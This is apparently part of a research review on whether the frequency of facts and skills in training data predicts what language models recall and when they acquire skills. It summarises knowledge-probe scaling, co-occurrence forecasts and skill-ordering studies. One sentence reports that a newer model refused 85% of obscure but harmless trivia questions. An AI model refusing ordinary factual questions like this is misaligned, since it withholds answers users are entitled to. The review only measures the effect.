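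In the capacity theory, a model fails on a rare fact because its capacity is better used for other information. Here, the model may instead have stored the fact too weakly to retrieve it. This would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that leading models store nearly all the facts tested but can't recall many of them.

The fit provides little evidence about which mechanism is right. Smith and colleagues chose the logistic function because it is convenient and stays between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that the theory does not require it. They could measure only the combined effect of several assumed power laws, so they couldn't check each assumption separately. The larger models may also have had better training data.

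### A rare topic is not a rare fact

According to the formula, a model needs about twice as many parameters (10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2.05) to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. But Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies implied that a model must be six to seven times larger to learn a fact that is ten times rarer.

The two figures measure different things, because *S* is the number of works on a topic and not the number of times the training data mention any one of them. If one field has ten times as many papers as another, its best-known papers may be mentioned only two or three times as often. The two figures would agree if the papers that models cite were mentioned about 2.3 to 2.5 times as often in the larger field.

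The models also selected which references to give, so a model prompted about a small field can list a few famous papers and omit the rest. Answering a quiz question requires one particular fact, however obscure.

Smith and colleagues came closer to measuring single items by looking up the citation counts of the references that models got right. The median count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, the median fell about 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in model size, whereas the biographies imply that the threshold frequency falls 14- to 19-fold. The median should fall more slowly than the citation count of the most obscure paper a model can recall, because large models still cite famous papers along with obscure ones.

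### A test sorted by model size

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) reports a much closer relationship between knowledge and model size. Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of increasing obscurity, on subjects such as when a museum opened or what a particular computer scientist works on. Li removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers and averaged each model's accuracy over the seven tiers. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, with an R² of 0.91.

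Li mainly uses the line in reverse, to estimate the sizes of private models, much as Gu and colleagues did with PopQA. To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from a line fitted to the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% band extends about 3.2-fold in either direction. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

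The R² of 0.91 is not directly comparable with the 0.60 that Smith and colleagues found. Li's figure is for averages over about 1,300 questions, while Smith's is for scores based on about ten references each. When Smith and colleagues averaged each model's score over all 24 topics, size alone gave an R² of 0.79. Li's models also cover a wider range of sizes, which raises R² even if the scatter is the same.

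Part of Li's result comes from how the test was built. Li used six "landmark" models, ranging from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort the questions into tiers. A question went into the fifth tier, for example, if Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, answered it correctly and Qwen3 235B did not. Li dropped the questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the total. These questions would have weakened the link between knowledge and size. Leaving a landmark out of the fit doesn't solve this, because the choice of questions stays the same.

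The link is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, since most of the 93 models were not used to sort the questions. SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI, provides another check because it was not sorted using Li's landmarks. Across ten open models, SimpleQA scores rose with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.90).

The estimates for private models were unreliable despite the close fit. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, by two other researchers, re-examined the first version of Li's work, which subtracted points for wrong answers. It found that the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although Li's paper said it did not, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had incorrect answer keys. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 more than sixfold, from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not yet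 give reliable sizes for private models, and later dropped the penalty for wrong answers, which led to the figure of 4.7 trillion.

### Do newer models know more for their size?

A line fitted to current models can forecast future ones only if it doesn't shift over time. Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no significant improvement over time among models of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. This result held under every variation tested in the re-examination of Li's first version. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month among models of the same size.

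This suggests that better training methods have improved reasoning much more than they have increased the number of facts a model of a given size can recall. But the upper end of the interval is still about 4 points a year, roughly the gain from making a model 1.8 times larger. Newer models may also decline to answer more often, and Li counts a refusal as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some models may therefore be able to recall more facts than their scores indicate.

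Individual models can also lie far from the line. Based on their scores, Li's method gives an estimate of about 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B and only 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which actually has 109 billion. Training choices can evidently make a large difference even if they produce no steady trend.

Obscure facts remain difficult at every size tested. None of the landmarks answered the questions in the seventh tier, and the best models got only about 22% to 28% of them right. Li suspects that some of those answers were lucky guesses.

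### Which facts will a model know?

Li's line has model size as its only variable, so it can predict how much a model knows but not which facts it knows. Li studied that question separately with 345 computer scientists from the test. On average, models recognised 7% of those with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. But citation count and the h-index, another citation measure, together explained only about 35% of the variation in recognition. Models often recognised people who had created widely used software but had few citations, probably because tutorials and documentation mention them.

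Li also compared questions about the names of places and institutions with questions about when they were founded. Accuracy on names was 30% for obscure places and institutions and 73% for prominent ones, while accuracy on dates was 26% and 47%. Writers often mention a famous bridge but rarely say when it opened, so a forecast for a single fact has to be based on how often that fact is stated.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked for the number of citations a paper needs before a model can reproduce its details. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 were real papers with some details wrong, and 17 did not exist. Among the real papers, the similarity between the generated reference and the true one correlated with the logarithm of the citation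 count at 0.75.

Niimi identified two thresholds. A logistic curve fitted to the similarity scores reached its midpoint at about 90 citations, and near-perfect recall began at 1,248 citations. Neither is a firm cut-off. The midpoint depends on the worst reference in the sample, because Niimi rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The upper threshold is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the near-perfect group, and GPT-4.1 still made mistakes about papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations.

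Some parts of a reference also needed more citations than others before the model got them right. Accuracy on titles and first authors rose steadily with citations, while co-authors and journals were mostly wrong below about 1,000 citations. Accuracy on the year of publication had almost no relation to citations. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a plausible year for the topic, but the prompt may also explain this. It was a request for recent papers with 2023 as the example year, and the four mistaken references that Niimi analyses in detail are all dated 2023.

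These thresholds describe one model, so they can't show how the required number of citations changes with model size.

### From a fitted curve to a forecast

Researchers who fit a curve to answers they already have from models can try different measures of frequency, scoring rules and types of curve until the fit improves. To make a forecast, they have to choose all three in advance. OpenAI forecast a skill when it registered predictions of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before training had finished. But it based them on the results of smaller models, not on how often anything appeared in the training data.

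Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks*, came closer to a forecast based on counts. They trained models with 1.6, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens of text, at a cost of $560,000, and searched that text for 12,468 facts. Their measure combines three counts. Let *p*(*s*), *p*(*o*) and *p*(*s*, *o*) be the shares of paragraphs that mention the subject, the answer and both. Then

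*I* = *p*(*s*, *o*) × log[*p*(*s*, *o*) / (*p*(*s*) *p*(*o*))].

The logarithm, which Qu and Xie also used for captions, corrects for how common each name is. Jiang and colleagues give the example of company headquarters. "Apple" appears in many unrelated contexts, so a paragraph that mentions it points less clearly to Cupertino than a paragraph that mentions Nvidia points to Nvidia's headquarters. They then took the logarithm of *I*, rescaled it to between 0 and 1, and raised it to the power 1 + 1/*P*, where *P* is the model's size in billions of parameters. Because the rescaled number is below 1, the final value is higher for larger models.

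This measure predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for co-occurrence counts alone. But these figures are for averages over groups of similar facts. The researchers also tested the model on each fact 400 times, using 20 different wordings, and compared its accuracy with the prediction. The typical error for a single fact was 0.21 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly lower than the 0.24 to 0.26 for co-occurrence counts.

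The measure can be calculated before training, but the line that converts it into accuracy cannot, because Jiang and colleagues fitted that line to the answers of the finished models. Their formula also assumes that size soon stops mattering. It gives a fact with a rescaled score of 0.5 a value of 0.25 in a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.47 in one with 13 billion, and the value can never exceed 0.5. Li found that knowledge continued to grow in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, as did Smith and colleagues, so the formula would probably underestimate what such models know. The later published version, *Beyond Scaling* (2026), covers 24 models and reports an R² above 0.7 for those with more than a billion parameters.

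### Count first, predict, then train

A proper test would use a corpus that nobody had yet trained a model on. Researchers would choose several thousand facts and count the passages that state each one. They would train a few small models on the corpus and fit a curve to the models' answers. They would then publish the probability that a much larger model will know each fact, and only then train that model by the same method.

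Forecasters would also need to decide beforehand what counts as knowing a fact. Models can't always recall the facts they have stored, so a forecast could be right about what a model has stored but wrong about what it can answer when asked directly.

One way to score the forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A 30% forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 if the model answers incorrectly and 0.49 if it answers correctly. The average penalty should be lower than that of two simpler methods. One gives every fact of the same type, such as every birthplace, the same probability. The other uses the small models' answers to each question and ignores frequency. If frequency-based forecasts don't improve on the second method, a developer who can afford to train small models gains nothing by counting how often facts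 appear in the training data.

To test whether frequency causes learning, the researchers could also choose some facts at random and add or remove statements of them before training.

The Wikipedia corpus of Gottesman and colleagues already has labels for 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities, so researchers could start a small version of the test without a new count of names. They would still have to check which passages state each fact. Counting also takes much less time than training. Jiang and colleagues took about a week on 600 processors to count their facts, but about four months to train their largest model.

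## Does frequency also set the order in which skills appear?

Nobody has yet shown that language models learn skills in order of how often those skills appear in their training data. Different models learn a set of skills in much the same order, and when small artificial tasks are equally difficult, models learn the more frequent ones first. But researchers have rarely counted skills in a real corpus, because they can't search for a skill as they would for a fact, by looking for text that mentions both its subject and its answer.

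The argument that skills should follow frequency starts from facts and needs several more premises:

1. Models learn common facts before rare ones.
2. A skill, like a fact, has a frequency that someone can count before training.
3. Skills are separate, so learning one neither requires nor speeds up another.
4. Skills are about equally hard, so each takes about the same number of exposures.
5. A model acquires a skill at a definite moment.

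If all five assumptions hold, ranking skills by frequency also gives the order in which models learn them. Similar assumptions underlie the quantization model, where facts and skills are ranked together as quanta.

### Facts and words

Models learn common facts earlier on average, but frequency poorly predicts when a model will learn a particular fact. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that counts of single words, word pairs and word triples in the corpus predict when three small Pythia models acquire a fact. These counts are available before training begins.

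Knowing a word falls between knowing a fact and having a skill, because a word's occurrences are easy to count but using it well means judging many different contexts. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four models on books and Wikipedia articles and followed 611 words from a checklist used in research on young children. They measured each word's surprisal at about 200 points in training. Surprisal is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the word in a sentence where it belongs. They counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached for that word.

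The logarithm of a word's frequency explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned it, but about 1% of the variation in when children did.

Part of this close fit probably comes from how learning is measured. Chang and Bergen found that models begin by predicting words according to their overall frequency, whatever the context. Suppose a model chooses among 30,000 tokens, so random guessing gives a surprisal of 14.9 bits, and its best surprisal for a certain word is 3 bits. The word counts as learned when its surprisal falls to the halfway mark, about 8.9 bits. If the word makes up 1% of the text, predicting it from frequency alone gives a surprisal of 6.6 bits, which is already below that mark. Frequency alone would not bring a rare word's surprisal that low.

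Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, therefore tried other measures, including whether a model avoids a word where it does not belong and how closely its probabilities match those of a larger model. Many still followed frequency closely, but others were harder to predict. Some never settled at a stable value, so it is hard to say when the model learned the word. Frequency thus sets the order in which models learn to predict words, but it is less clear that it sets the order in which they master them.

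Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, found that across five training runs, models learned more frequent tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them. They argue that some abilities nevertheless depend on others that come first.

### What could someone count?

There are at least three ways to count a skill. The table uses addition as an example.

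| What to count | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the task | Texts containing "add" or "sum" | Most practice does not name the skill |
| Worked demonstrations | "23 + 18 = 41" | Demonstrations take many forms and differ in value |
| Texts that need the skill | A receipt that ends with a total | Finding them takes something that already has the skill |

The easiest way to estimate a skill's frequency is to count how often text mentions it by name, and these counts sometimes predict performance. GPT-4 sorted words much better in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions far less often. Researchers can count demonstrations of a skill exactly only when they write the demonstrations themselves, as in the experiments on comparing countries and calculating slopes.

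The theories are about texts that need the skill. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, use "demand" for the share of training examples that require a particular computation. To predict the total on a receipt, for example, a model has to add. But the method that produced the first candidate quanta grouped tokens using the gradients of a model that had already finished training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that quanta found after training often do not match any skill a person would recognise. A count based on these quanta also depends on the finished model, so it can't support a forecast made before training.

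A developer could work around this by having an existing model label which texts in a new corpus require addition. That might work for skills that existing models have, but it would not help with a skill that no model has yet shown, the kind forecasters would most like to predict.

### A test using names

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether the frequency of a concept's name predicts when models acquire the concept. Their concepts are qualities a reader might look for in a text, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. These are closer to skills than to facts, because applying one means judging a text the model has not seen.

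In their method, one model labels a set of texts according to a concept. A second model sees 30 of the labelled texts and writes a rule to explain the labels. The researchers then check how well this rule reproduces the first model's labels on other texts. They repeat this with models of different ability to get a curve for each concept, and take its midpoint as the level of ability at which models acquire that concept.

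To measure frequency, the researchers looked up the words in each concept's name, and each pair of neighbouring words, in the Dolma corpus and averaged the logarithms of the counts. If frequency drives learning, weaker models should already have the concepts with common names, which would give a negative correlation. Before looking up any counts, the researchers decided that they would count a correlation as support for this idea only if it was −0.35 or stronger in both model families they examined. They applied this rule to 37 concepts that sufficiently able models could grasp from the name alone. None of the 12 versions of the analysis met it, and most of the correlations were slightly positive. Across 1,270 concepts, the correlation was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.09.

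This is good evidence against using counts of a concept's name as a predictor, but weak evidence against frequency itself. "Active voice" is one of the most frequent names in the set, yet models acquire the concept late. Both words are common in texts that have nothing to do with grammar, so their frequency is a poor measure of how often a model sees a sentence described as active or passive. The words and pairs in the names appear about a million times each on average, so the test provides little evidence about very rare concepts. Dolma is only a stand-in for the private corpora of the models tested. "When" here refers to the level of ability at which finished models have a concept, not a point in a training run.

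Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that their count is a coarse proxy and leave co-occurrence counts for later work. For facts, switching from counting single names to counting co-occurrences made a large difference. Until someone finds an equivalent for skills, researchers can count in advance only the skills they put in the training data themselves.

### The same order in different models

Researchers can observe the order in which skills appear even if they can't count them. Liu and colleagues propose the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills coming before the combinations built from them. They wrote 91 tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. One simple task turns "run" into "running" and another capitalizes a letter, while a composite task chains the two to turn "run" into "RUNNING".

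They then tested checkpoints of ten models from four families. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and the checkpoints covered up to the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. The models first learned to copy and, in simple cases, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Next they learned, roughly in this order, to change the case of letters, to form plurals and make similar word changes, and to translate single words. Harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks came last.

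The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 over all 45 pairs of models, and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, so two models that failed on the same hard tasks had a higher correlation. The average therefore partly reflects which tasks models learn at all.

The agreement also depends on using a fixed pass mark. When Liu and colleagues set the mark at 80% of each model's best score on the task, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair of models it was only 0.08. They suggest that a weak model can reach this relative mark early without being good at the task. Another possible reason is that a fixed mark partly ranks tasks by the score models eventually reach. If models peak at 82% on a task, they will pass 80% late even if they began learning it early. The shared order may therefore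 reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as when models learn them.

Liu and colleagues did not measure frequency, and their result is compatible with both explanations. Facts rank in nearly the same order of frequency in different web corpora. If the same is true of skills, frequency alone should lead models trained on different corpora to learn them in a similar order. The order should also be similar if some skills are harder than others. Copying, for instance, is both very simple and useful in almost any text that repeats a name.

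Comparing two of the models partly tests whether frequency sets the order. Amber trained mainly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, yet the correlation between the orders in which they acquired skills was 0.87, higher than the average. If frequency mainly determined the order, such different mixtures should have changed it more, unless most of these skills are about equally common in both, which is impossible to tell without counts.

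In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints covering three kinds of architecture and two corpora. In every case, the models' predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then those of word pairs, then those of longer and longer sequences. Frequency and complexity could each explain this order, since a long sequence is more complex than any shorter sequence inside it and can't be more frequent.

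### Forecasting a task from its neighbours

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change over training without using any of that task's own scores. For each task, they extracted a function vector, a list of numbers that summarises the model's internal state when it performs the task. They then estimated a held-out task's learning curve from those of tasks with similar vectors.

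The predicted curves matched the real ones with an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. The typical error was 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers used only simple tasks as neighbours, the error grew by an average of 13.5 points, so composite tasks must share something that their components lack.

The method reconstructs when a skill appeared, but it can't be used to predict this before training. The function vector comes only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the model must already be able to perform the held-out task. The method also uses the other tasks' scores from the same training run. It could still spare a developer some testing.

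### Skills that need other skills

The premise that skills are separate fails most clearly in an experiment in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025). The experiment extends the odd-or-even tasks used to test the quantization model. In each of four simple tasks, the model must determine whether four particular digits, out of 64 zeros and ones, have an odd or even sum. In the composite task, it must do the same for all 16 of these digits together.

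When small networks were trained on all five tasks in equal amounts, 27 of 40 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it within 2 billion. The second group trained on at least as many composite examples, so it failed because it lacked the simpler tasks. A network that can already compute whether each group of four has an odd or even sum only needs to combine four answers to solve the composite task.

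A forecast based only on how often the composite task appeared would have been exactly wrong here. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and do not know whether real skills depend on one another as strongly. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) reports a milder version of the effect on more natural material. It identifies pairs of skills, in three-digit addition and in a collection of written instructions, where a model learns one skill faster from a mixture of both than from the same amount of training on that skill alone.

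In the language models that Liu and colleagues tested, composite tasks came no earlier than either of their components in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite task came before one component, and in 3 it came before both. If a composite task and its two components arrived in random order, the composite task would come last a third of the time, so 54 of 76 is well above chance. But the 54 cases include any composite task that a model never learned, because such a task counts as coming no earlier than its components. Many of the composite tasks that involve spelling a word backwards stayed at zero throughout training, so the figure may overstate the support for the hypothesis.

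The three exceptions, in which the composite task came first, all involved picking out the first letter of something. A model that can give the first letter of a translated word, but not yet the first letter of a sentence, is presumably getting the answer another way. A list of prerequisites drawn up in advance may therefore be wrong, because models don't necessarily do a task the way a person would.

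Even unrelated skills can interfere with one another. In the Domino model, a common skill delays a rarer one until the network has finished learning the common skill.

### Rare patterns learned from common ones

A skill can also appear earlier than its own frequency suggests, because a model has learned something similar elsewhere. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied an unusual English construction, "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural. Their corpus of 100 million words contained 2,448 examples, in about 0.02% of its sentences and other utterances. A model scored a point if it rated the correct form above all four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so random choices would score 6.25%.

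Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, while those trained on the same corpus without any of the 2,448 examples still scored 47%. The researchers' search might have missed a few examples, but they checked for this and reached the same conclusion.

In another version, they kept the frequency the same but rewrote every example in an order that English does not allow, like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on these examples scored only 37% when tested on the invented order. Unlike the real construction, the invented one has hardly any related patterns elsewhere in English. When models had seen no direct examples of the real construction, removing some of its related patterns, such as "a few days is all we need", made them rate it as less likely. Removing an equal amount of other text had a much smaller effect.

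Two patterns with the same count can differ by more than 30 points, and a pattern with a count of zero can score higher than one with a count in the thousands. The number of direct examples still accounts for the rise from 47% to 70%. Models also generalised better when the examples used many different adjectives, numbers and nouns.

Feng and Frank (2026) report another grammatical gap that word counts do not explain in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*. Words such as "ever" usually need another word in the sentence, such as "only", to be acceptable. Models trained on recorded speech from children's homes were about 32 points better at judging sentences with words like "ever" than models trained on computer-written dialogue for children. Differences in how often words like "only" appeared in the two corpora did not account for the gap.

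Training on data other than natural language can also help a model acquire skills sooner. In *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026), a model with 254 million parameters trained first on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, such as deriving Q from "P implies Q" and P, and then on about 100 billion tokens of web text. On 17 tasks from the Implicit Curriculum suite, it reached an average of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than a model trained from scratch. Both models trained on the same web text, so the frequency of the skills in that text can't explain the difference. Extra training alone is not enough to explain it either, because the same amount of initial training on sorting and other simple procedures led to a final average no higher than that of the model trained from scratch.

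### Difficulty and luck

Skills that appear equally often in training data can still differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained small transformers to compute a string of output digits from a string of input digits. Each output depended on some of the inputs, and the model had to discover which. The models learned the task when each output depended on very few inputs or on nearly all of them. When each output depended on an intermediate number of inputs and the string was 32 digits long, they made no progress, even though every training example was practice at the task.

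The model was slow to learn which inputs to attend to. When the researchers nudged the attention layers towards the right inputs in a 16-digit version of the task, the model learned it almost immediately. A skill that depends on a few scattered words in a long passage may therefore take far more exposures to learn than an equally common one that depends on the previous word.

Chance also affects whether and when a model learns a skill. Baherwani and colleagues tested five small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten copies of each that had started training from different random values. In one test, a model read a list of numbers from 1 to 9, then the same list up to 8, and had to continue with 9. All ten copies of the two largest models learned this, but some copies of the smaller ones never did. The copies that learned it did so at widely different points in training,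 although larger models tended to learn it earlier.

The copies all learned from the Pile, so differences in frequency can't explain why one succeeded and another failed. At most, frequency can predict an average over many runs, which limits forecasts for a single run, especially of a small model. This is consistent with the stable order that Liu and colleagues found, since they used mostly larger models and checkpoints tens of billions of tokens apart, which would hide smaller shifts in timing. Of the five premises, the premise of equal difficulty has the least support.

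### Progress before a skill shows

Models often seem to acquire a skill at a definite moment. In the counting test, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Baherwani and colleagues showed that much of the change was in the attention patterns. When they copied the patterns of the 16 most important parts of the attention layers from the later checkpoint into the one just before the jump, the earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one did.

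But learning may begin well before the jump. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known solutions, including adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of the tasks, the loss of the best models barely improved over a wide range of computing budgets, then fell steeply.

Naidu and colleagues looked inside the models for the intermediate results that a standard method would use, such as the carried digit in addition. They trained a simple statistical program, called a probe, to read each result from the model's internal state. The probes could read some of these results while the loss was still almost flat. The researchers call these results quiet features, because the model has learned them but does not yet give better answers.

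A probe might pick up information that the model doesn't use. To check, the researchers erased the carried digit from the internal state of a model that had mastered 16-digit addition. Its loss rose from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing something at random made almost no difference. Erasing another feature, a digit of the first number, had no such effect in 16-digit addition but a large one in 32-digit addition. So at least some quiet features are part of the skill.

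The features did not always appear in the order the standard method uses them, and some pairs appeared at the same time even though one feature depends on the other. Several also faded after the loss fell, perhaps because larger training runs led to a different solution.

A skill may become visible only when the model learns its last missing part. Minniti and colleagues show this in a small network trained on 32 tasks, each combining a part unique to that task with a part shared by all of them. On one task, the loss fell partway when the network learned the unique part, stayed level, and fell again when it learned the shared part. If the parts of a real skill differ in frequency, a single frequency count for the whole skill won't reliably predict when either drop happens.

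### Frequency weighed against difficulty

Minniti and colleagues also derive a rule that keeps frequency but drops the premises of equal difficulty and separateness. For a skill *q*,

time to learn *q* ∝ κ(*q*) / *p*(*q*),

where *p*(*q*) is the share of training examples that need the skill and κ(*q*) is its difficulty given what the network has already learned. Doubling the frequency halves the time, and so does halving the difficulty. Learning a prerequisite lowers κ for every skill that builds on it.

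When all skills are equally hard and none depends on another, frequency is the only one of these factors that can set the order in which they are learned. The researchers tested this case with 64 tasks that each used two digits. More frequent tasks tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. This is the best evidence that frequency can order skills, but it comes from a toy problem, and even there the order was not perfect.

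In a second test, some tasks built on others, and the researchers varied only how often the advanced tasks came up. When these were 1.1 times as frequent as the basic tasks, the network learned the basic ones first. When they were five times as frequent, it learned most of the advanced ones first, apparently without building on the basic ones. The formula explains this change in order. If an advanced task is three times as hard as the basic one when learned without its prerequisite, it takes 3/1.1, or about 2.7, times as long to learn in the first case and 3/5, or 0.6, times as long in the second.

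Frequency can therefore determine when a model learns a skill, which route it takes, and which other skills it needs first. Forecasting with the formula requires knowing both *p* and κ in advance. Co-occurrence counts give a rough value of *p* for facts, and κ probably varies little among facts of the same type, but researchers have no reliable way to measure either value for skills in ordinary text.
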